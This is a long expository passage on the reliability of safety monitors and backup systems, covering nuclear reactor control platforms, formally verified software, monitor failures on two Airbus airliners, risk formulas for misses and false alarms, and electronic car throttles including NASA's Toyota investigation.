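British regulators faced a similar question when two French companies, EDF and AREVA, sought approval for the UK EPR, a new reactor. The original design relied on two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000, and, unlike Sizewell B, had no simple backup. The companies claimed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵ for the first platform, 10⁻⁴ for the second, and 10⁻⁹ for the two together, which is the product of the two figures.

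The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* judged that the claims for the individual platforms would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear standards and guidance normally allow no claim below 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based system. The regulator also found the design too complex. The same company had originally developed both platforms, many systems were connected, and less important systems could send commands to more important ones. When the companies used more credible failure rates in their risk calculations, the plant's estimated risk rose close to or beyond the regulator's basic safety levels.

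The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, used Sizewell B for comparison. It reported that the claim for Sizewell B's primary system alone was 10⁻⁴, ten times stricter than the requirement Littlewood and Rushby report. For the most frequent faults, the claim for both systems together was 10⁻⁷. This is a hundredth of the 10⁻⁵ that Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared causes, so their bound could support that claim only with a much smaller C. EDF and AREVA were claiming a figure a hundred times lower still, without a hard-wired system.

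In April 2009 the regulator raised a formal issue with the companies and suggested a hardware backup, like the one at the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland, as a possible solution. They agreed to add one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) records the changes:

- The companies weakened their claim for Teleperm XS from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.
- They weakened their claim for SPPA-T2000 from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻².
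- They added a non-computerised safety system with a claimed probability of failure of 10⁻³, to protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed completely.
- They made the network connections from the main protection system to less important systems one-way, with any exceptions to be justified individually.

The suggestion later became a condition, and the regulator would not agree to the start of safety-related construction until the companies had revised their safety case to cover the backup and shown that it was sufficiently different from the computer systems.

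The three new figures again multiply to 10⁻⁹. Each is easier to defend than the original claims, but Littlewood and Rushby's argument does not justify multiplying them. The backup's 10⁻³ is an ordinary probability of failure on demand, not a probability of imperfection, so correlated failures are still a concern. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore told the companies to justify their figures for the systems in combination as well as separately.

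It also found a possible common cause of failure in the equipment that processes sensor signals. The main protection system and the non-computerised backup shared some sensors, whose signals passed through the same processing equipment. Some of that equipment, such as the modules for temperature sensors, was computer-based. A fault there could therefore disable both the computer systems and the backup that was meant to work without computers. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, this risk is part of C, and a simpler backup would not have reduced it.

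The companies later proposed using different types of equipment to process the sensor signals and different types of modules to pass commands to the plant's pumps, valves and other machinery. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted these proposals and the safety case for the backup in its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), before the companies had produced the detailed design.

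## Small verified programs: how close to fault-free they have come

The case for a simple backup at Sizewell B depends on the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby put this probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, based on judgement. To support such a figure, engineers can test a small program or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Researchers have also searched for faults in programs that already had such proofs, and their results are the best guide to how far the proofs can be trusted.

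### How many tests are enough

Suppose a monitor fails on a random demand with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a monitor that fails at exactly that rate would pass every test only 1% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

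For p = 10⁻³ and 99% confidence, the required number of tests without a failure is −4.605 / −0.0010005, or about 4,600. For p = 10⁻⁴, it is about 46,000. Accepting 95% confidence reduces both numbers by only about a third, while each tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many tests.

These numbers are manageable for a monitor that seldom has to act, because testers can simulate the demands. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year would need 23,000 years of service to meet 46,000 of them, but if each simulated demand takes a minute, the tests take about a month. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate the expected testing time before one failure for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, assuming each test lasts a tenth of a second. The testing would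 take 1.14 million years if the system handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it handles one a month. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody also has to judge whether each output is right.

This shortcut helps more with misses than with false alarms. A monitor may read its sensors many times a second, and any reading could set off a false alarm, so testing for false alarms is closer to the case with ten inputs a second.

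The formula also assumes that the tests match real use and that testers can tell reliably whether the monitor passed. Bloomfield and Rushby add the condition that nothing changes over time, as it would if memory slowly filled up. In the restaurant kitchen, 46,000 successful tests of a clean heat detector would be little evidence that one coated in grease works.

If the monitor fails the 40,000th test, engineers in effect have to start the count again after repairing it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure.

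### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

With p at 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 4.6 billion tests, which would take almost 9,000 years at one minute each. More test equipment shortens the testing, but not enough for a system that runs continuously. For their ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculate that even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one expected failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

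Testing a program and repairing each fault found would take too long to reach the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after a handful of repairs. Engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

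The even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby use come from Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system about which engineers know only that it has run for t₀ hours without failure:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. Engineers who know more than that can claim more, but most of the claim then comes from what they knew beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only 1,000 hours. The engineer must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins.

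The belief that a program has no dangerous faults might come from the record of the method used to write it. If a method has produced such programs n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next program is imperfect. Supporting a probability of imperfection of 10⁻² would take 98 successes in a row, and 10⁻⁴ would take 9,998. Somebody would also have to know that each of those programs was free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence of this kind for most methods. They thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they considered the set of such problems empty.

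### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification. Engineers first write the specification in a formal language. For the kitchen, it might require the program to send the gas valve a command to close whenever the heat detector has read above a set temperature for two seconds. They then prove that the program does this for every possible sequence of readings, including those nobody would think to test. Long proofs by hand tend to contain mistakes, so engineers use software to check every step.

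Even a machine-checked proof depends on things outside it, which engineers call the trusted computing base. These usually include the specification, the proof checker, the compiler (which translates the program into processor instructions), the operating system and the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce errors in proofs. They were more worried that the formal description used in a proof may not match the real program and its surroundings.

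The best-known verified program of roughly the size that Anderson had in mind is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, and seL4 controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. At that ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of C, the 100,000 lines of Sizewell B's primary system would need a proof of more than two million lines, which is a practical reason for keeping a monitor small if it is to be verified.

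The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and about 600 lines written directly in processor instructions were all correct. For some processors, later work removed the need to assume the compiler was correct by proving that the compiled instructions matched the C code. A 2011 study of compilers showed that this assumption was worth removing.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

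Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, they suspected that compiler, much as a voter does in N-version programming. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler they tested, including some that engineers routinely use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

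CompCert, one of the compilers tested with Csmith, has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program should. The faults that made it produce wrong instructions were in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, a newer version still in development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no such errors, after about six years of processor time. Yang and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), report this result and add that CompCert had none of the faults in the middle stage of translation that they had found in all the other compilers.

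The testing formula cannot give a valid failure rate from those six years of testing, because Csmith's programs are not a representative sample of what people write. They combine features of C in unusual ways, which makes them a harsh test in some respects, but at the time they contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers (the usual way for computers to represent fractions). Comparing the compilers is more informative, because the same tests found faults in the middle stage of every unverified compiler and none in that stage of the verified one.

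Later tests did find failures in CompCert after its developers added a longer integer type. According to a reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, apparently from one of those developers, Csmith found several cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Stopping is a fairly safe way for a compiler to fail, since it produces no faulty program. A monitor that stops during a fire is much more dangerous, so its specification must require it to keep running as well as to make correct decisions.

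### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when messages arrive late and, in some cases, when computers crash. The rules for doing this are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers found 16 faults by reading the code and specifications, disrupting the network and disks, and checking whether faults in one system also occurred in the others.

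| Where the faults were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool treated a crash of the proof software as a success |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's example programs repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |

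Nine of the 11 faults in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Most arose because the verified program relied on something its surroundings did not provide. Chapar's proof assumed that the network never lost or repeated messages, but the servers communicated by a method that can do both. Verdi's server was written to receive each request in one piece, and crashed if it received only part of one.

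Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching. In a sample of 555 faults that users and developers of four unverified systems in practical use reported over one year, 12 were protocol faults. Fonseca and colleagues warn that the totals are not comparable, because the unverified systems do far more and have many more users. But the protocols are where proof should have made a difference, and it seems to have done so.

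The claim that the verified code had no faults depends partly on how one classifies a crash in Verdi. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that the tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the faults in the surrounding code, but anyone relying on the server would have seen verified code crash.

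The fault in IronFleet's build tool was more alarming, because it could have invalidated any proof. The tool ran the proof software on each file and checked its report for errors. If the proof software crashed, the report listed no errors, so the tool accepted the file and built the program even if it was wrong. The proof software in the published package could not start, because the package combined a 64-bit version of it with 32-bit libraries. This resembles the fault that Liao found in NeMo Guardrails, where the detector worked but nothing acted on its result. A simple precaution is to run the tools on a few incorrect programs and check that the tools reject them.

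IronFleet's specification also omitted the requirement that each request be carried out only once, even if the network delivered it twice. The system did protect against this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a fault, because their definition of correct behaviour did not include the requirement. A user who assumed that the proof covered it would have been mistaken.

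Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or tools that hides it. In the connecting code, one mistake is enough. As with N-version programming, the two mistakes may have a common cause. The pattern also partly reflects the scope of the search, which excluded the operating system, the core of the proof software and the hardware.

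### From verified code to a trustworthy monitor

In Littlewood and Rushby's argument, perfection is a property of the whole backup, including any unverified parts. By that standard Verdi and Chapar were both imperfect, however good their protocols were. Fonseca and colleagues found faults that made the running servers misbehave in both systems, but none in IronFleet. IronFleet also had the fewest unverified parts, and its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet. Both of the other systems had faults involving that limit. Three prototypes are too few to estimate a rate, and all were far larger than a typical simple monitor. Still, they do not support assuming that a verified program has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect.

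A small monitor may do better if it connects to little else. A program that reads one sensor and closes one valve needs no disk or network, so most of the mistaken assumptions in Verdi and Chapar could not arise. Fonseca and colleagues found the faults at interfaces whose code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so a low line count offers little protection if the code handles networks and disks. They recommend listing what the verified part expects of its surroundings and testing the connecting code against that list. Their test tools could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

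Proof and testing can also support each other. Bloomfield and Rushby's tenfold gain from 95% prior confidence is well short of what a one-in-a-billion target requires, but they suggest gaining the rest in stages. In its first year, a new system might run in only a few aircraft, for 100,000 hours in total. With enough prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing without failure could justify that first year, and a year without failure could then help justify using more aircraft the next. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but argue that the risk is tolerable at every stage if the prior confidence is justified. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, so a software update or a new environment can weaken the evidence from earlier operation.

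Even then the specification may be wrong, as it was for the monitors on two airliners.

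## Two airliners whose monitors had the wrong requirements

On 8 February 2005, one engine of an Airbus A340 stopped over the Netherlands for lack of fuel and a second began to fail, although the aircraft had more than 25 tonnes on board. A monitor had detected that the first engine's tank was nearly empty, but other software discarded its signal. Nearly eight years earlier, a monitor on an Airbus A300 had blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. Both monitors met their designers' requirements, which were wrong.

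### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

The A340, registered G-VATL, was flying from Hong Kong to London for Virgin Atlantic. It stored its fuel in eight tanks. Each of the four engines drew on its own inner tank in the wing. During the flight, pumps and valves refilled the inner tanks from a centre tank, two outer tanks and a trim tank in the tail. Two fuel computers could control the pumps and valves, but only one, the master, sent commands at any time. *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007) is the official British account of what went wrong.

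Each computer tested itself continually and set its own health level, from 0 for no faults to 7 for a failed processor. The healthier computer became the master. But the levels did not always reflect whether a computer could still control the fuel. A computer that lost the circuit for sending commands to the pumps went to level 4. A software error could put the other computer at level 5 merely because a temperature sensor in one of the tanks was faulty, and the computer that couldn't move any fuel would then be the master. One of these sensors on G-VATL had a loose connector.

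Something like this probably happened at 19:34 UTC, about three hours after take-off. The master, most likely computer 2, lost its command lines to the pumps and valves and the data buses (shared data lines) that carried its warnings to the cockpit. Barnett shows that the pump commands had separate lines, although Littlewood and Rushby blame a data bus for their loss too. Computer 1 could still work out which valves should open, but it did not take over, probably because earlier faults had left it with a worse health level. The investigators could not establish either computer's health level or the original fault, because both computers passed their tests afterwards and each stored only the last eight faults of a flight.

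Each computer also contained a monitor that calculated the fuel quantities by a different method. If its computer did not send a low-fuel warning when one was due, the monitor was supposed to cut off that computer's outputs so that the other computer could take over. A programming error had removed this ability, but the error had no effect until the outputs failed.

Because no commands reached the valves, the inner tanks slowly emptied. The table shows what should have happened as the fuel in engine 1's tank ran down.

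| Time (UTC) | Fuel in engine 1's tank | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Transfer from the centre tank, or a warning that it had failed |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Transfer from the trim tank, or a warning |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Transfer from an outer tank, or a warning |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low-fuel warning from the master computer |
| About 03:05 | 704 to 840 kg | Backup low-fuel warning |

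The pilots received none of these warnings. All but the last, the backup warning, depended on the master's failed data buses. The backup came from separate units that read the probes in the tanks and sent a signal when the fuel fell to a fixed volume. At the rate the engine was burning fuel, that signal came 20 to 25 minutes before the engine lost power at 03:28. But the flight warning computers, which show alerts to the pilots, discarded the signal because computer 1 was still sending data, and they accepted it only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can judge the fuel level more accurately.

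The pilots had little chance of noticing the problem. They opened the fuel display six times in the hours before the engine stopped, never for much more than 12 seconds. The total on board was correct, the figures stayed green because only the master could turn them amber, and the pilots did not have to check how the fuel was distributed. When engine 4 began to fail, the captain opened valves that let the engines share fuel, and the engine recovered. The pilots then started to transfer fuel by hand, which worked, but the arrows that normally show fuel moving also depended on the master, so the pilots thought the transfer had failed and searched for other procedures. They landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

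Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy. The fuel computers used this idea to choose their master, and the flight warning computers relied on a similar one when they discarded the backup signal. This was a common-cause failure in the requirements, so writing the two programs separately would not have prevented the failure.

Barnett recommended that a computer with failed outputs should never be master, and that the backup signal should always trigger a warning. Airbus changed the software and added wiring to carry the backup signals directly. European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners, whose fuel systems can be much more complicated. The European regulator agreed to work on a rule for large airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had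 drafted a rule on low-fuel warnings in 1987 and withdrawn it in 2002. It declined to review existing airliners for the problem.

### The blank displays on Flight 903

American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, on 12 May 1997. The NTSB (1997), the US board that investigates air accidents, attributed the stall to the pilots, who let the airspeed drop too far while levelling off and then used poor recovery techniques. The aircraft was at 16,000 feet and rolled to extreme angles left and right, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004). The monitor made the recovery harder, though it did not cause the stall or the rolls.

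The monitor was meant to detect faults in an avionics bus, which carries data between the aircraft's electronic units. It checked whether the data were physically plausible. Littlewood and Rushby report that it treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. But the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor classified the correct readings as a bus fault and triggered an automatic reset. The pilots' main displays went blank for a while.

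The NTSB wanted the FAA to require a software change to prevent such a reset during an upset, a severe departure from normal flight. It also noted that the airline's manual described what pilots would see if the display computers failed, but did not mention that a fast roll could cause this.

An airliner should never roll at 40 degrees per second in normal service, so a reading above that limit would usually mean bad data. Raising the limit would have prevented this false alarm, but it would also have let more bad data through, which can be dangerous too. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 that had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the data on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

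### Meeting a requirement and tracking the danger

A monitor cannot detect most dangerous events directly, so its designers choose a property it can check, such as a roll rate below 40 degrees per second, and treat a violation as a sign of the event. Littlewood and Rushby call the match between violations and events the property's fidelity. A low-fidelity property can cause missed events or false alarms even if the monitor checks it without error.

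A mathematical proof could show that the monitor on Flight 903 raised an alarm whenever the roll rate exceeded the limit, but not that such a roll rate meant a bus fault, since that depends on how aircraft move. The limit might work almost perfectly in level flight and fail in every violent stall. Littlewood and Rushby therefore measure fidelity as a reliability, meaning how often the property gives the right answer in the conditions of use, and do not include it in the monitor's probability of imperfection. Even if an assessor is 99.9% sure that the program has no faults, the monitor may be wrong much more often than once in 1,000 emergencies.

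The backup monitor on G-VATL checked for low fuel in the tanks that fed the engines. This is a late sign that the fuel system has failed, because a full tank takes hours to empty. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel instead. At 19:41, engine 1's tank had fallen below its refill level while more than five tonnes remained in the centre tank. A monitor that checked for this combination could have warned the pilots almost eight hours before the engine stopped. It also seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

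The master computer already had a similar check, which should have produced the first warning in the table. But it could send that warning only through its own outputs, which had failed. Besides a better property, the monitor therefore needed its own route to the pilots and a rule that let it warn them whatever state the fuel computers were in.

### Putting misses and false alarms in one formula

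At Sizewell B, the bound multiplied the primary system's probability of failure by the backup's probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby extend this to a monitor that watches a continuously running component, and add the cost of false alarms:

Risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The symbols in the first half concern misses:

- c₁ is the cost of a miss.
- M₁ is the rate of misses due to mechanisms that the monitor shares with the monitored component, such as sensors.
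- F_A is the rate at which the monitored component fails dangerously for other reasons.
- P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure.

The second half concerns false alarms:

- c₂ is the cost of a false alarm.
- M₂ is the rate of false alarms due to shared mechanisms.
- F_B2 is the rate at which the monitor raises false alarms if it has a fault that can cause them.
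- P_B2 is the probability that it has such a fault.

As at Sizewell B, the first half assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. The second half doesn't need a similar worst-case assumption about false alarms, because F_B2 allows for an imperfect monitor that raises them only occasionally.

Suppose that a miss destroys an aircraft and costs $1 billion. The monitored component fails once in 100,000 flying hours, so F_A is 10⁻⁵. Let M₁ be 10⁻⁸ and P_B1 be 10⁻³. The first half of the bound is then:

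$1 billion × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³) = $20 per hour

Without a monitor, the expected cost of these failures would be about $10,000 per hour. A monitor with a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect would therefore remove nearly all of that cost, and half of what remained would come from shared mechanisms.

For false alarms, suppose M₂ is also 10⁻⁸ and tests support a value of 10⁻³ per hour for F_B2. The result now depends heavily on how serious the consequences of a false alarm are.

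| Cost of a false alarm (c₂) | Probability of a fault that causes false alarms (P_B2) | Risk from false alarms, per hour | Total risk, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | $10 | $30 |
| $10,000 | 10⁻³ | $0.01 | $20.01 |
| $1 billion | 10⁻³ | $1,010 | $1,030 |
| $1 billion | 10⁻⁵ | $20 | $40 |

A monitor that certainly has such a fault adds only $10 per hour if a false alarm costs $10,000. But if a false alarm can destroy the aircraft, even a one-in-1,000 chance of such a fault adds $1,010 per hour, about 50 times the risk from misses. To bring this down to $20, assessors would need to be 99.999% sure that the monitor had no such fault.

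The difference arises because a miss requires both a failure of the monitored component, which is already rare, and an imperfect monitor. A false alarm requires only a fault in the monitor, which runs all the time. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that where false alarms are costly, P_B2 may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests can show, without a single false alarm, that F_B2 is about 10⁻³, a P_B2 of around 10⁻³ may be enough.

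Aircraft guidelines already allow designers to rely on a monitor in this way. They suggest that a Level A system, the most demanding level of assurance, can combine a main component developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A. Rushby associates Level C with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and Level A with 10⁻⁹. By the formula, the pair could reach a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if P_B1 were below 10⁻⁴ and shared mechanisms caused fewer than one miss in a billion hours, and the designers would have to justify the false alarms separately.

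On G-VATL, an unnecessary low-fuel warning would probably have made the pilots work through a checklist. If the designers silenced the backup to avoid such warnings, they accepted a risk of engine failure to spare pilots a little work. But frequent false alarms can also make people slower to respond to a real failure. Crews on this type of aircraft could expect a fuel-computer fault message on about half of their flights, usually because two processors' clocks had drifted apart. Barnett found that these faults had become so routine that crews effectively disregarded them after resetting the computer. The formula leaves out how false alarms affect responses to real failures, because it adds the harm from misses and the harm from false alarms separately.

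Flight 903 shows another difficulty in choosing c₂. Blank displays may be a minor nuisance in level flight on a clear day, but a roll rate above 40 degrees per second is likely only when the pilots are already in serious trouble. An assessor should therefore base c₂ on the harm from a reset during an upset, rather than the average harm over all flying hours.

Even with the right cost, the formula would not have predicted the false alarm on Flight 903, because P_B2 covers faults in checking the chosen property and the monitor checked its property correctly. An assessor would have to estimate separately how often a correct monitor would raise an alarm when the bus was working. The formula is useful for comparing designs once the property is known to be good, but a tiny P_B2 is little evidence of safety if the property is poor.

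### Reliable components in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, objects more broadly to this kind of calculation. She argues that many accidents come from interactions among components that each work as specified, so making the components more reliable does not necessarily make the system safe. Even a monitor that is almost certainly perfect could contribute to an accident.

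Flight 903 fits her objection closely. The sensors reported the true roll rate, the monitor applied its limit and the reset worked as designed. The danger came from the combination of these in an aircraft that was already out of control. G-VATL fits less well, because the master computer's outputs failed and a programming error disabled one of the monitors. But the flight warning computers followed their specification when they discarded the backup signal, so more reliable versions would have discarded it too.

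Littlewood and Rushby largely accept this diagnosis. They argue that critical aircraft software generally meets its detailed requirements, and that faults often lie in the requirements or appear only when components work together. A monitor that checks those same requirements will therefore add little. They propose that monitors instead check properties taken from the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole system is safe enough.

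The requirements for a fuel computer mostly describe tasks, such as opening a valve when a tank falls below a set level. A safety case would also describe conditions that must always hold, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. A monitor can check such a condition without identifying which component broke it, so it would raise an alarm whether a valve had stuck, a computer had lost its outputs or two correct programs had given conflicting commands. The conditions are often simple, so software tools can generate the monitor from a formal statement of them, with a proof that it will detect every violation.

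This is a good answer to Leveson for systems like the A340's fuel system, where engineers can measure the dangerous condition directly and the pilots have hours to respond. It also makes the monitor less like the component it monitors, since the monitor checks a condition while the component carries out tasks. Littlewood and Rushby argue that assessors can then treat their doubts about the monitor and the component as separate, except where the two share mechanisms. That seems too optimistic if the same engineers wrote both the safety case and the component's requirements.

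The proposal helps less when nobody can find a good property to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby concede that a better monitor for the bus on Flight 903 was probably not feasible within that subsystem, and that the aircraft needed larger design changes. One option was a bus that keeps working when part of it fails. Another was to add checksums, which would have detected corrupted data without requiring anyone to decide how fast an airliner can roll. A checksum is a number the sending unit calculates from the data before transmission. If the receiving unit repeats the calculation and gets a different number, the data changed on the way.

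Safety cases can also be incomplete. Littlewood and Rushby point out that if the safety case is sound, the component already satisfies the properties being monitored and the monitor is unnecessary. The monitor is there in case the safety case is wrong, but a monitor built from that case can catch only some of its errors. It can detect a violation when the case states the right condition but wrongly concludes that the component will maintain it. It probably won't check for a dangerous interaction that the case omits.

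A monitor's response is also part of the system and can create a new interaction. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want engineers to choose the property, the response and the required reliability together, as part of the safety case. For Flight 903, engineers would have had to ask what the pilots would lose if the displays reset while the aircraft was rolling out of control.

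## Car throttles: monitors that are themselves monitored

In older cars a cable joined the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. With an electronic throttle, sensors measure the position of the pedal, a computer calculates how far the valve should open, and a motor moves it. A computer fault could therefore open the throttle while the driver's foot is off the pedal. But a car, unlike an airliner, can quickly reach a safe state. If the motor loses power, springs return the valve nearly to its idling position, so the monitor only has to cut that power in time and doesn't have to control the engine.

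### The three levels of E-Gas

A group of German carmakers, including BMW and Volkswagen, agreed on a common design for monitoring electronic throttles, called E-Gas. It has three levels:

- Level 1 controls the engine. It reads the pedal and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.
- Level 2 monitors Level 1. It separately calculates the permissible torque, which is the most turning force the engine should be producing given what the driver has asked for, and compares this with an estimate of the actual torque.
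- Level 3 monitors the processor that runs the other two levels. A separate chip sends the processor questions and cuts power to the throttle motor if the answers are wrong or late.

Level 2 can be simpler than Level 1 because it needs only an upper limit on torque. Level 1 has to keep the engine running smoothly and cleanly in all weather, while Level 2 can calculate roughly and allow a margin for error. If the driver releases the pedal and the torque stays too high for longer than a set time, Level 2 intervenes. Widening the margin reduces false alarms but lets small unwanted accelerations through.

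Level 2 has an obvious weakness, since a processor that has begun to calculate wrongly could corrupt both levels at once. Level 3 is there to catch this common-cause failure, and it works as follows:

1. The chip picks a number from a set and sends it to the processor as a question.
2. The processor uses the number in a series of test calculations, which also record whether the parts of Level 2 ran in the right order.
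3. The processor combines the results into an answer and returns it within a fixed time window.
4. The chip compares the answer with the correct one. A wrong, late or missing answer raises an error count.
5. If the count reaches a limit, the chip cuts the power.

The question keeps changing, so a crashed processor can't pass by repeating an old answer. The chip needs a list of correct answers, a clock, a counter and a switch, but no information about engines. Engineers can build it without any software.

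The chip can fail too, so the processor tests it by occasionally giving a wrong answer on purpose and checking that the error count rises. When the car starts or shuts down, the engine computer also tests whether the switch cuts the power. The processor and the chip thus monitor each other, which protects against a single fault in either but not against a cause that disables both. If both fail, only the springs are left, which need neither electricity nor software.

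A correct answer shows that the processor is calculating properly, but the engineers may still have chosen the wrong torque limit for Level 2. E-Gas is therefore as vulnerable to wrong requirements as the monitors on the two airliners were.

### Why silence must count as failure

Level 3 is an elaborate version of an older device, the watchdog timer, a hardware counter that counts down and restarts the processor when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the counter before then, so the processor restarts only if the software fails to do so.

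A crashed program cannot report that it has crashed, so a monitor that only waits for error reports cannot tell a crash from normal operation. The monitored component therefore has to keep showing that it works, and the monitor has to treat a missing signal as a failure.

The same reasoning applies to the monitor's own output. Suppose the gas valve in the restaurant kitchen needs a current from the heat detector to close. If the wire breaks, the valve will stay open during a fire. If the valve instead needs a current to stay open, a broken wire will shut off the gas. The second design causes more false alarms, since every loose connection shuts off the gas, but it turns a latent fault into one the cook notices at once.

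A watchdog timer proves only that the code that resets it is still running. An engine computer runs many tasks, which are separate programs that take turns on the processor, and one task can stop while the others continue. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* recommends that every active task check in before the timer is reset. Resetting the timer from an interrupt routine is especially risky. The hardware triggers this short piece of code at regular intervals, so it may keep running when much of the other software has stopped.

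### What NASA found in Toyota's throttles

Between 2000 and 2010, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, received 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry.

The Camry's engine computer had a main processor and a monitor chip with its own software. The throttle motor could run only while both sent an enabling signal, so a missing signal was treated as a failure. Restarting either one removed its signal. The pedal and the throttle each had two sensors. The main processor cut the fuel if the engine exceeded 2,500 revolutions per minute while either pedal sensor showed that the driver had released the pedal. But the monitor chip did not repeat the main processor's calculations,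 so it had no equivalent of E-Gas's permissible torque.

NASA's software team spent four months on the source code, which ran to more than 280,000 lines, using automated analysis and simulations. It found no defect that would open the throttle on its own. It did describe a hypothetical software failure that would escape detection, for which all of these conditions had to hold:

- The main processor opened the throttle although the driver had not pressed the pedal.
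- Fuel injection and ignition continued to work, and the fuel cut did not act.
- Something kept resetting the watchdog timer.
- The main processor's messages to the monitor chip looked normal.

NASA could not devise a test for this failure. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, but cautioned that the lack of proof did not rule out such a failure. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, left out this caution when he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

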